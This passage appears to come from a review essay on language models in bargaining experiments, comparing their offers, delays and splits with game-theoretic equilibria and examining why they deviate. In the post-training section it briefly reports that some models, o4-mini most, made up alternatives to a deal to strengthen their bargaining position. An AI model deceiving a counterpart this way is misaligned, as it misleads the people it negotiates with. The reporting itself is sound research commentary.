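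Thirteen models, all now superseded, played about 33,700 of these games against one another or against themselves. The games averaged fewer than three decisions each. Even the shortest game has two decisions, an offer and a response, so most games must have ended in the first round.

Shapira and colleagues score each outcome on two measures. Efficiency is the sum of the two discounted payoffs as a fraction of the pot, so an immediate agreement scores 100% whatever the split. Fairness depends on the share p that the first proposer gets before discounting:

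fairness = 1 − 4(p − ½)²

An equal split scores 100% for fairness, a 60–40 split 96%, and an 84–16 split 54%. Failing to agree also scores 100%, because both players get nothing.

Regression estimates show small effects after adjusting for the models and the other settings. Allowing messages raised efficiency by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the other conditions, and fairness by 0.9 to 1.7 points. A known limit of 12 rounds lowered efficiency by 3 to 4 points. When players knew each other's discount factor, efficiency was 1.2 to 2.9 points lower and fairness 2.8 to 3.8 points lower. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this information is harmful only when players can send messages, but their estimates show losses with and without messages.

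Fairness drops, as expected if players used the information to press an impatient opponent, but the drop is small. Moving every pair from an equal split to about 59–41 would lower fairness by 3 points. In equilibrium, a first proposer with a discount factor of 0.95 facing a player with 0.8 would get 83% of the pot, for a fairness score of 56%. The score is also the same for 80–20 and 20–80 splits, so it can't show whether the more patient player got the larger share.

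### When the buyer knows more

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave one player private information. A seller and a buyer negotiate the number of units and the total price. Each unit costs the seller 30 dollars to make, and the buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. A buyer with high demand can therefore gain by pretending that demand is low and the deal is worth less.

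Ordering the average demand maximises the combined profit. At that quantity, the last unit has a 50% chance of selling, so it brings in 30 dollars on average, which is what it costs.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players choose best replies given their beliefs and update those beliefs from each other's moves. Liang and Xu took the seller-first equilibrium from Feng, Lai and Lu (2015) and derived the buyer-first one themselves. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the players agree at once. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round 2. The low-demand buyer orders slightly less than 40 units, which deters a high-demand buyer from copying its contract. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

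Liang and Xu tested nine models, one from each of three capability tiers at OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model played both sides of 240 negotiations of up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu gave the models both discount factors and the profit formulas, and told them to seek the highest discounted profit and never accept a loss. They also told the models that proposers get a larger share than responders, but moving first made little difference. Buyers got 54% of the combined profit when they made the first offer and 53% when the seller did.

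The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, on contracts that achieved 95.4% of the highest possible combined profit before discounting. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, so after discounting they kept only 66.2% of the possible profit, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. One source of delay was the opening offer from sellers who moved first. It averaged about 60 units, which is halfway between the two best quantities and so wrong for either buyer.

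More capable models wrote better contracts but took longer. The top tier achieved 98.9% of the possible profit in 3.25 rounds, and the lowest tier 91.0% in 2.75. The models were asked for discounted profit, however, and by that measure the two tiers were level at about 65%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is the extreme case, with 98.7% before discounting and 50.8% after. Liang and Xu describe the longer bargaining as a sign that capable models search for better terms, but as a group the top models gained no discounted profit from the extra rounds.

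### Deals at a loss

Liang and Xu call an agreement irrational if either side accepts an expected loss. The top-tier models never made such agreements when playing against themselves, and the middle tier made them in 0.6% of deals. In the lowest tier the rate was 19.2%, almost entirely because of GPT-4o-mini at 36.2% and Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0%. These were the only two models without a reasoning mode. The third model in that tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has one, and its rate was 2.9%. The two non-reasoning models were also the oldest, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning made the difference.

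Many of these deals look like arithmetic errors, although a player that wanted agreement strongly enough would also accept a loss. One seller proposed 45 units for $900 and claimed that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. A buyer wrote in its private reasoning that it would make a small profit on a contract that would lose it $239. Buyers overpaid in 79% of the irrational deals, and they have the harder calculation, because their revenue depends on uncertain demand while sellers only have to multiply quantity by cost.

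The rates measure only how often both sides agree to a losing contract. When a model plays against itself, a competent proposer may never offer the other side such a contract, so the near-zero rates for better models don't show that they lack a bias toward agreement.

### Differences between developers

Against copies of themselves, models from different developers divided the profit differently. The table shows the buyer's share.

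| Developer | Top tier | Middle tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

Games between top-tier models from different developers suggest that Qwen3-Max got 91% as a buyer against itself because it is a weak seller, not because it is an exceptionally tough buyer. Against the other two models, it got about 60% as a buyer but kept only 27% as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro, which split almost equally with itself, had the best result in both roles against the others, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

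A share from self-play therefore depends on how the model's behaviour as buyer compares with its behaviour as seller, and can't be read as a preference for one side. A model that is equally tough in both roles will look fair-minded.

Liang and Xu also removed the messages, so the models exchanged only numbers. Profit before discounting fell from 95.4% to 92.8% of the maximum, which fits GLEE's finding that messages help a little. Buyers still got the largest average share with Alibaba's models, 67%, so persuasive language can't fully explain this. But OpenAI moved ahead of Google, as the average buyer's share rose from 40% to 52% for OpenAI's models and fell from 50% to 46% for Google's. Liang and Xu write that the order of the three developers persisted, but their figures for individual models support this only for Alibaba's first place. Most of OpenAI's rise came from GPT-4o-mini, whose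 buyer share rose from 40% to 64%, though GPT-5-mini's also rose, from 42% to 51%.

### Taking discounting out of the prompt

In another 540 negotiations, Liang and Xu removed every reference to discount factors, patience and time pressure, and stopped discounting the payoffs. They compared the results with those from the games in which both players had a discount factor of 0.9.

When each round cost the models a tenth of their profit, negotiations lasted 3.39 rounds on average, and 8.5% reached agreement in the first round. When delay cost less, the average rose to 4.02 rounds and first-round agreement fell to 4.3%. Efficiency before discounting, the buyer's average share and the rate of irrational deals did not change significantly. The models therefore respond to the cost of delay, but the effect is modest, since they averaged more than three rounds even at the higher cost.

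In the other versions of the game, the models also finished negotiating sooner when the buyer lost more from delay. Negotiations lasted an average of 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9, but 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. In theory, this change should affect the terms of the deal but not its timing, since the equilibrium length is 1.25 rounds in both cases.

### Do shares follow patience?

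Liang and Xu's main experiment gives the most direct answer, because they tested four pairs of discount factors and recorded which side gained. The table shows the buyer's share of the combined profit before discounting, averaged over the nine models.

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Equilibrium buyer share | Models' buyer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
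| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The more patient side does better when the difference in patience is large. Between the first row and the last, the equilibrium share rises by 78 percentage points, while the models' share rises by 31, about two fifths as much. In the games between top-tier models from different developers, the buyer's share rose from 46% to 81%, a slightly stronger response.

A moderate difference in patience had almost no effect on the models' bargaining. When the buyer's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the seller's stays at 0.9, the buyer's equilibrium share drops by 26 points, but the share the models reached stayed within half a point. When both sides are equally patient, the buyer gets about half in both theory and practice, so that case can't distinguish a player who calculates the equilibrium from one who splits the surplus evenly.

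Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But the factors in their analysis, which don't include the model's developer, explain only about 15% of the total variation, so patience explains about 14% of the total. Most of the variation comes from the developer, the particular model and chance.

Even so, these models respond more to patience than people did in Güth and Tietz's two-round experiment, where average offers rose by only 6 points when the equilibrium offer rose by 80. The two games are too different for an exact comparison, and Liang and Xu's prompt includes the discounting formula. But a fixed attachment to equal shares can't fully explain the models' behaviour, and neither can the assumption that they want only discounted profit and correctly calculate how to get it.

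The other two experiments add less on this point. Fu and colleagues tested only one pair of discount factors, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.4 would still offer 40 if player 2 were the more patient one. A model that reasons backwards would raise its offer in that case, as would one that divides the pot in proportion to the discount factors. With values of 0.5 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, for example, the equilibrium opening is 40 and the proportional one is 62. GLEE covers 16 pairs, enough to test such rules, but its fairness score alone isn't sufficient because it ignores which player is ahead.

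Models didn't always earn more when the prompt described them as more patient. In a further analysis, Liang and Xu assumed that the buyer's real cost of delay corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, and compared what buyers earned when the prompt told both sides that it was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. In equilibrium, the buyer's share rises with the buyer's discount factor. Yet five of the nine models earned more as buyers, on average, when the prompt understated their patience. Depending on the model, they agreed more often, got better terms or settled sooner. As sellers, all nine did best on average when the prompt gave 0.9.

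## What can prices and concessions reveal about patience and other motives?

When the prompt gives each player a discount factor, a researcher can compare the agreed split with the one that theory predicts. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues at Google (2024) instead gave their models no discount factors and inferred the models' patience from the agreed prices.

### From a price to a discount factor

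Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, bargained over a single item. The item cost the seller c and was worth v to the buyer, so they were dividing a surplus of v − c. The seller made the first offer, and the two took turns until one accepted or ended the conversation. In the games used to estimate patience, each side knew both c and v.

Deng and colleagues describe a price p by its normalized price bias, its distance from the midpoint between cost and value as a fraction of the surplus:

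bias = (p − (c + v)/2) / (v − c)

A bias of 0 is an equal split, and at 0.5 the seller gets the whole surplus. The seller's share is therefore the bias plus one half. In Rubinstein's game, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) when both players are equally patient, so

bias + ½ = 1/(1 + δ)

and solving for δ gives

δ = 1/(bias + ½) − 1

The researchers fixed the cost at $1,000, varied the value from $1,000 to $2,900, and averaged the bias over values of at least $2,000, where it was fairly stable. When they told both players in the prompts that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, the average bias was 0.28. For a buyer with a value of $2,000, that means a price of $1,780. The formula gives δ = 1/0.78 − 1, or about 0.28, which matches the bias only by coincidence. When they told both players to be patient, the bias was 0.13, which means a price of $1,630 and a δ of 1/0.63 − 1, or about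 0.59.

Taken literally, these estimates imply very impatient bargainers. A player with δ = 0.28 would rather have $30 now than $100 one round later. But the "impatient" prompt only instructed the seller to settle for a slightly lower price if necessary, and nothing in the game made a later deal worth less. The number of rounds would be a useful check on the estimate, because a player with δ = 0.28 loses 98% of the deal's value by waiting three rounds.

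The estimate also assumes that the two players are equally patient. A bias of 0.28 is consistent with a δ of 0.28 for both players, but also with 0.5 for the seller and 0.36 for the buyer, or 0.9 and 0.74 respectively. Equal patience is a reasonable assumption when the same model plays both sides with mirrored prompts, but an instruction to hurry could affect buyers and sellers differently.

### Discounting or habit?

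Deng and colleagues' main argument for the Rubinstein reading is that the seller's share stayed roughly constant as the surplus grew. In Rubinstein's formula, the share depends only on the discount factors. When the buyer's value rose from $2,000 to $2,900, the surplus almost doubled, but the bias fluctuated around the same level. They consider this enough evidence, for a qualitative analysis, that the models have "some kind of internal discount factors".

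The test excludes some explanations, such as a fixed markup. A seller who always added $500 to its cost would get 50% of a $1,000 surplus but only 26% of a $1,900 surplus. However, a seller who habitually settles for 78% of the surplus would also pass, as would players with fixed Fehr-Schmidt weights. Doubling every payoff in the Fehr-Schmidt function doubles utility, so the best split stays the same.

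Splitting the difference would have the same effect. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, an overview from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that people are especially likely to propose the price halfway between the last two offers, and that these proposals seem to work. Suppose the seller first asks for the whole surplus, the buyer offers the seller 26% of it, and they meet halfway. The seller gets 63%, the same share as in the "patient" condition. This result doesn't depend on the size of the surplus or require any discounting.

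The seller's advantage from moving first isn't strong evidence for the formula either. In *An experimental study of sequential bargaining*, Ochs and Roth found that people who moved first had an advantage whether or not the equilibrium predicted one.

The price difference between the two prompts is harder to explain as a fixed habit, but the prompts differed in more than patience. The "patient" version told each player to keep negotiating even after an acceptable offer if a better one seemed possible, and to treat the other side's limit as the target price. The "impatient" version left out both instructions. A buyer who obeys an instruction to close quickly will accept an early offer, and early offers favour the seller because the seller speaks first. This raises the price even if neither player weighs money now against money later.

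In another condition, where both players had the "impatient" prompt but only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the bias fell to about 0. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the buyer's information advantage, which is plausible. The formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that both sides are informed. Using it anyway would lead to the conclusion that both players were perfectly patient, even though they had been told to hurry.

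A model that always splits equally would also look perfectly patient, since a bias of 0 gives δ = 1. Many people would too, because according to Heggedal and McKay, an equal split is the most common outcome in alternating-offer experiments, including those in which delay is costly.

### Assigning the discount factors

A researcher can separate patience from habit by giving the players unequal discount factors, telling both players the factors, and then swapping them. The table shows what share of the surplus a seller who moves first would get if the players followed Rubinstein's formula or one of two habits.

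| Seller's δ | Buyer's δ | Rubinstein | Seller always takes 77% | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77% | 77% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 59% | 77% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 38% | 77% | 50% |

A single unequal pair may not be enough to distinguish a seller who always takes 77% from one who calculates the equilibrium. The two look the same in the first row and differ only in the other rows.

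The supply-chain experiment by Liang and Xu had this design, and all nine models moved the split towards equality when patience was very unequal. Because the prompts give the discount factors, the results can also be used to check how well shares reveal patience.

When the buyer had a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller 0.4, buyers got 71% of the profit. A researcher who knew the buyer's discount factor and inferred the seller's from Rubinstein's formula, averaged over who moves first, would get about 0.77, almost twice the true value. With the discount factors swapped, buyers got 40%, which implies a discount factor of about 0.85 for a buyer whose prompt specified 0.4. The formula ignores the seller's uncertainty about demand, but its predictions for these two cases are within about two percentage points of the equilibrium for the actual game. The error arises because the method treats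 any tendency towards an equal split as patience on the weaker side.

*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome when people bargained with unequal discount factors. People adjusted their opening proposals in response to the previous period's agreement, and the model that best fit their behaviour included a bias towards refusing unequal offers. A language model that keeps no memory between games can't learn in this way, but fairness and calculation are still hard to separate in its behaviour.

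### What a single refusal reveals

A refusal can put a limit on patience without assuming that the players are in equilibrium. Suppose a player who wants only money refuses an offer of x and then asks for y, expecting the other side to accept in the next round. Refusing makes sense only if δy is at least x, so

δ ≥ x/y

If the player refuses 40 points and asks for 60, its discount factor δ must be at least 0.67. If it asks for only 45, δ must be at least 0.89, because it is waiting a round for just 5 more points. If it sees an 80% chance that a request for 60 will be accepted, and expects nothing otherwise, δ must be at least 40/48, or 0.83.

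Acceptances set upper limits on δ. A player who takes 40 points while believing that a request for 60 would succeed next round has a δ of at most 0.67. With enough refusals and acceptances, a researcher could narrow δ to a small range.

*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) applies similar reasoning to alternating offers on eBay to estimate bounds on how much buyers and sellers valued the goods. Its weakest set of assumptions requires only that people accept and reject offers rationally. With language models, the researcher can put these values in the prompt, which leaves patience as the unknown.

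A conversation printed by Deng and colleagues shows how the bound works and how it can mislead. The seller's cost was $1,000, the buyer's value was $1,100, and neither knew the other's limit. The buyer offered $1,050, which would have given the seller a profit of $50. The seller refused and asked for $1,200, a profit of $200, so the bound on its δ is 50/200, or 0.25. The buyer refused that price but then accepted $1,100. A researcher who used the final profit of $100 would get a bound of 0.5 and make the seller look more patient than its choice shows, because the seller was seeking a profit of $200 when it refused.

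In the other conversation, the seller eventually lowered its price to the same $1,200, but the buyer walked away and both got nothing. The seller's prompt included an instruction to hold out whenever a higher price seemed possible, so the seller's refusals may reflect this instruction more than any patience of its own.

A preference for fairness can also make the bound wrong. Suppose a player refuses 30 points out of 100 and asks for an equal split. If it maximizes only its own points, its δ is at least 30/50, or 0.6. But with an envy weight of 0.5, the 40-point gap between the players reduces the value of accepting to 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. An equal split next round is worth 50δ, so the player would refuse with any δ above 0.2.

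Arithmetic errors have a similar effect, because a player who forgets to discount acts as if δ were 1. A player who wrongly believes that delay doesn't reduce payoffs acts the same way.

Some of these failures become visible when the researcher assigns the discount factor. In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 had a δ of 0.4 as responder. If it refused 30 points and then asked for 40, as it often did after a refusal, the implied lower bound on δ would be 0.75. Its assigned δ was well below that, so refusing would lower its discounted payoff. Without an assigned δ, the same refusal would look patient. The failure would then be detectable only if the player asked for less than it had just refused, because the bound would exceed 1.

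### Measuring a whole series of offers

The offers leading up to a price contain more information than the price alone. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fitted curves to the offers in a negotiation over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so any deal had to fall within this range, which has a midpoint of $230,000. Neither side knew the other's limit.

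Four small OpenAI models, all now superseded, each played both sides in 100 negotiations. Shah and colleagues compared them with people from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues. For each bargainer, they fitted the curve

y = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

where x is the turn and y the offer. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The curve can therefore describe a bargainer who holds firm, gives ground and then holds firm again. The middle of its range is d, and b is half the total distance between its two extremes. The parameter a controls how abruptly the offers change, and c shifts the timing.

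Shah and colleagues summarise each curve with two measures. The first, burstiness, is meant to capture the fastest rate of concession. The steepest slope of the curve is |a| × b dollars per turn, but they rescale a and b to between 0 and 1 across all the fitted negotiations before multiplying them. A burstiness of 0.5 therefore depends on the other negotiations in the sample and does not correspond to a fixed number of dollars per turn.

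The second is the Concession-Rigidity Index, or CRI:

CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T)

T is the number of turns, and 1.32/|a| is supposed to be the length of the period in which offers change at more than half their peak speed. A value near 1 means the bargainer concedes in a short burst, and a value near 0 means concessions are spread over the whole negotiation.

The constant should be 1.76, because the speed falls to half its peak where ax − c is ±0.88, not ±0.66. Correcting it lowers the values but doesn't change the ranking. The human buyers' value falls from 0.64 to 0.52. The lowest value, for GPT-4.1-mini's buyers, falls from 0.008 to −0.32, which is outside the range of 0 to 1 that Shah and colleagues define for the index.

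The index's name is also misleading, because the index measures when a bargainer concedes but not how much. A buyer who raises its offer by $10 every turn scores close to 0 ("flexible"), while one who gives up $10,000 in a single turn scores close to 1 ("rigid"). Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues describe the index as the fraction of turns in which a bargainer repeats an offer or refuses to concede, which is a different quantity.

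The table gives the medians for negotiations in natural language. The price bias, calculated from the median price, is 0 at the midpoint and −0.5 at the seller's minimum.

| Bargainer | Price ($) | Price bias | Burstiness (buyer / seller) | CRI as published (buyer / seller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230,000 | 0 | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228,500 | −0.15 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.61 |
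| o4-mini | 226,300 | −0.37 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225,000 | −0.50 | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225,000 | −0.50 | 0.18 / 0.47 | 0.01 / 0.58 |

When the players exchanged only numbers, the median prices were within $500 of these. The model sellers' concessions are about as bursty as human sellers', but the model buyers concede more gradually than human buyers do. Shah and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1-mini's buyer is too compliant, but its median purchase was at the lowest price the seller could accept, so if either side gave in too easily, it was the seller.

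Shah and colleagues also interpret the buyers' offers, which centred on $225,000, as a failure to infer how much room there was to bargain. But the buyer prompts they print, which come from a follow-up experiment, include the words "Your target price is $225,000". If the main experiment used similar wording, buyers who stuck to that figure were following instructions. Sellers played by several models also revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions, which would lower the price whatever the buyer wanted.

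### When one side is under pressure

The follow-up experiment varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. For example, one seller had to sell the house quickly in a recession, while another had many interested buyers and no need to hurry. If the models bargained as theory predicts impatient players will, the seller in a recession should have got a lower price.

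The median prices show little sign that buyers or sellers under pressure got worse deals. When the prompt included details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano at $233,800 or more. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $235,000 and the comfortable one $226,300, the reverse of what we would expect. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers paid more when they were under pressure, $233,800 against $230,000, but its sellers got $232,500 in either position.

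Verbal cues about urgency therefore affected prices less reliably here than in Deng and colleagues' experiment, which changed the wording for both sides at once. Even a clear change in prices would not have isolated the effect of patience, because the scenarios changed urgency and alternatives together.

### Why a curve doesn't identify a motive

The fitted curves are uncertain. Negotiations lasted five or six turns on average. If each turn is one offer from either side, each bargainer made about three offers, which is too few to determine a curve with four parameters.

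Some concession paths don't fit the tanh curve, which moves in only one direction. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes buyers, especially those played by GPT-4o-mini, that made an offer and then lowered it. Fitting the curve would hide these reversals, which are among the clearest signs that a bargainer isn't pursuing a consistent plan.

A curve can fit a buyer's offers well without revealing the motive behind them. Suppose a buyer offers $225,000, then $227,000, then $230,000. It may want an equal split and be approaching it politely. It may care only about money and be learning from each refusal that the seller's minimum is higher than it thought. Or it may be getting anxious about losing the deal. The curve is the same in all three cases, and so are its burstiness and rigidity.

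A bargainer can concede smoothly without having any motive. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. The program doesn't model the other side or take fairness into account, yet it reached a deal in 99.9% of the negotiations where one was possible.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 13 language models against a programmed opponent and sorted them into five bargaining styles based on their price paths, how often the model rather than its opponent accepted, and how much the model earned. For example, some models open with an ambitious price and hold it, while others open ambitiously and then concede. No model changed style across six kinds of opponent, so price paths can help predict how a model will bargain, even if they don't explain why it bargains that way.

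To find out why models earned less than they could have, Zhang and colleagues varied what the models knew about their opponent. The researchers had programmed the opponent, so they knew its price limit, urgency and aggressiveness. In one version they gave the model the correct probabilities for these traits, and in another they gave it the traits themselves. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the correct probabilities closed 18% of the gap to the best attainable profit, and knowing the traits closed another 53%. Most of its shortfall therefore came from not knowing enough about the opponent, which a price path alone would not have shown.

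The other 29% could reflect poor planning or a goal other than profit, because the benchmark measures the gap against a player who wants only profit. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even when the opponent's traits were known. A strong wish to agree is unlikely to explain this, since the model closed only 52% of possible deals in the standard version.

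## Why do language models settle far from the equilibrium?

Most of the models described so far offer more than the equilibrium share, refuse offers they would do better to take, or haggle for several rounds when delay costs them money. A few err in the other direction and propose splits that the responder will probably reject. Six explanations are worth testing. Several can be true of the same model, so a useful test checks something that one explanation predicts and the others don't.

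### The equilibrium may be bad advice

People often refuse the equilibrium offer, so a model that offers more may be accurately predicting what they will accept. If so, the equilibrium is the wrong standard for judging its offers.

If so, a model should offer less to a responder who will accept anything. As the responder in the ultimatum game, it should also accept every positive offer, because it moves last and doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction.

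Forecasting partly fits proposers' behaviour. GPT-5.4's usual opening of 40 points may have been a good one against people, and four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models offered less to an AI than to a person when they played for themselves. Forecasting fits responders' behaviour badly, because it can't explain why five of those six models stated minimum acceptable offers between 10 and 47% of the pot, or why GPT-5.4 refused offers worth more than its own counteroffers.

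Generosity also looks like a poor way to earn money from other language models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament among five models, all since superseded: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model haggled as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 consumer goods. Neither side knew the other's price limit. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree.

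The most aggressive opener, o3, got the best results. As seller, it started at about three times its cost, while the others started at about twice theirs, and then lowered its price enough to close the deal. When a profitable deal was possible, o3 reached one in 95.6% of negotiations as seller and 98.0% as buyer, the highest rates in both roles. It also took the largest share of the surplus, 77% as seller and 47% as buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got 24% of the surplus, yet it closed only 86% of the possible deals, fewer than any other buyer.

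A high opening is safer here than in the ultimatum game because the seller can lower its price in the next round. The five models differ in many ways besides their openings, so o3 may simply have been a better negotiator. Still, a model that conceded early in this market to avoid losing the deal would have overestimated that risk.

### Training on approved answers

Companies first train a chatbot's base model to continue text, then adjust it with example answers and human ratings. The second stage, called post-training or alignment, favours answers that raters approve of. If raters approve of equal splits, post-training could make a model generous, in which case its base version should be less generous.

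In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) addressed a different question. They compared 120 base models with their aligned versions to see which better predict what people do. For bargaining, they used 1,788 decisions by people to accept or reject offers in GLEE's alternating-offer games. These people didn't know that their opponents were language models. The researchers gave each model the rules, the person's role and the conversation so far, and measured the probability of "accept" against "reject" as the next word. They then correlated these probabilities with the people's decisions.

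The comparison excluded pairs in which either model put too little probability on the two words, or in which neither predicted people even moderately well. The base model predicted better in 75 of the remaining 79 pairs, and the aligned model in the other 4. The base models' advantage grew with size, from a median difference in correlation of 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those of 14 billion or more. Across all the games in the study, base models still predicted better about five times as often as aligned models when both had the same format, so the chat format isn't responsible.

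Aligned models predicted first-round bargaining decisions better in 61 pairs, and base models did in 32. But from the second round on, base models predicted better in 82 pairs and aligned models in only 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that people retaliate and return favours as a negotiation goes on, and that post-training suppresses this behaviour because raters wouldn't endorse it.

The study calls the effect a normative bias, but "normative" can describe either what people approve of, such as an equal split, or what game theory prescribes, such as an offer of 1%. The study directly measured the second kind. In games played once, with two options for each player, the aligned models' predictions correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. If post-training had the same effect in bargaining, it would bring models closer to the equilibrium.

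The bargaining result doesn't show which way post-training moves a model. The standard prompt put the model in the person's role, so its probabilities may be close to how it would respond if it were playing. But correlation doesn't depend on the overall level, so a model that was 20 percentage points more likely to accept every offer would have the same correlation with people's decisions. The models also only accepted or rejected offers, so the data don't show how much they would offer.

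Theory does suggest why aligned models vary so little. In the standard form of post-training, the probability of an answer ends up proportional to

(base probability) × e^(r/τ)

where r is the answer's reward, and a smaller τ lets the reward pull the model further from its base version. Suppose a base model would accept an offer 60% of the time, accepting earns 1 unit more reward than rejecting, and τ is 0.5. The weight on accepting becomes 0.6 × e², or 4.43, against 0.4 for rejecting, so the trained model accepts 92% of the time. Modest approval turns a mixed response into a nearly fixed one. This fits the near-identical replies that Araujo and Uhlig got from most of their models, but which answer becomes fixed depends on what the raters rewarded.

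Post-training also differs between companies, which could be why Anthropic's models offered more than OpenAI's newest ones in Affonso's experiment. But it doesn't reliably make models bargain honestly. Shah and colleagues found that some models, o4-mini most of all, made up alternatives to the deal to strengthen their position.

### Repeating what people do

A model could also offer 40 or 50% because people do. Its training text contains ordinary haggling and decades of reports on the ultimatum game. If it is imitating people, its choices should resemble theirs even where the human answer makes no sense.

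Some responses fit this explanation closely. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from the fact that people often refuse less than 20%. Qwen3-32B kept something like a human threshold after Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing earned 40 points. The base models' success at predicting people also supports the explanation, because it shows that a model can learn how people bargain from text alone, before anyone rates its answers. The GLEE conversations are less familiar than the ultimatum game, although some may have been in the models' training data.

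In other respects the models aren't much like people. People rarely offer more than half, while Mistral 7B and the small Llama do so on average. In the dictator game, people give away about 28%, whereas Llama 3.1 8B gave 46% in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. In Shah and colleagues' house negotiations, listening and asking about the other side's needs made up about 30% of the tactics people used, but less than 5% of each model's.

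The dictator figures suggest a variant that is harder to rule out, in which the model has learned what people say is fair rather than what they do. People write about sharing more generously than they share, so this model would give half, while one that had learned what people do would give 28%. It is almost impossible to distinguish this variant from the effect of post-training by looking at a finished chatbot, since both predict an equal split.

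### A direction inside the model

Besides asking where generous behaviour comes from, researchers can look for it in the model's internal activity while it answers. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each producing a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. If generosity has a common internal source, changing a small set of features should change choices in several games.

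*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* tests this on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the model two dictator-game prompts that differed only in calling it "generous" or "selfish". On average, it gave away 49% of the pot when called generous and 22% when called selfish. The researchers compared its internal activity under the two prompts and selected the 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) that best captured the difference and kept the same sign across eight variations of the wording.

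They then changed the features directly, keeping the "generous" prompt but overwriting selected features with their values under the "selfish" prompt. Overwriting one group of 328 features had the largest effect, cutting the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Overwriting a group of 327 others cut it by 1.0 point, and a random group of the same size by 0.6. Features in the first group are relatively active when the model solves maths and logic problems, and those in the second when it makes quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. The researchers take this as a hint that fairness in the model is closer to deliberation than to reflex, but they warn that the labels only describe when the features are active.

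The test most relevant to bargaining used a neutral prompt with no persona. The researchers combined the features into a single direction and steered the model by pushing its activity along it. Generous steering moved dictator gifts towards half, and selfish steering moved them towards zero. Although the researchers found the direction using only dictator games, it also affected the ultimatum game, where generous steering raised the proposer's offers and the responder's minimum acceptable offer, and selfish steering lowered both. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient may return some. The model sent 16% of its money without steering, 43% with generous steering and 3% with selfish steering.

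This is the strongest evidence that generous choices in different games share a cause within one model. But the rise in the responder's minimum suggests an attachment to equal shares more than altruism. A responder who cares more about the other player should accept worse offers, because refusing leaves that player with nothing, and so should one who cares more about reaching a deal. A model that demands more as responder while giving more as dictator behaves as though its envy and guilt weights, α and β, had both risen.

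Steering might also move the answer towards 0 or 50 without involving any view about the other player. In each of these games, the model answered with a single number (the amount given, the amount sent or the minimum accepted), and a higher number was always more generous or fairer. Many of the selected features directly promote words such as "zero" and "minimal" or "split" and "50". Steering changed almost nothing on three arithmetic puzzles used to check for a general shift in numbers, but a puzzle with one right answer may be harder to move than an open choice. A better check would be to ask the model how much it wants to keep. Selfish steering should then raise the number, whereas a simple push towards 0 would lower it.

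Even if the direction represents fairness, the experiment doesn't show where it came from. It could have come from post-training or from the pretraining text.

### Knowing the payoffs without using them

The accounts above all assume that a model's choice sensibly reflects a forecast, a norm or a preference. A model might instead have all the information it needs to earn more but fail to use it. If so, it should describe the payoffs correctly but make choices that earn less than it could, even when no one benefits from the mistake.

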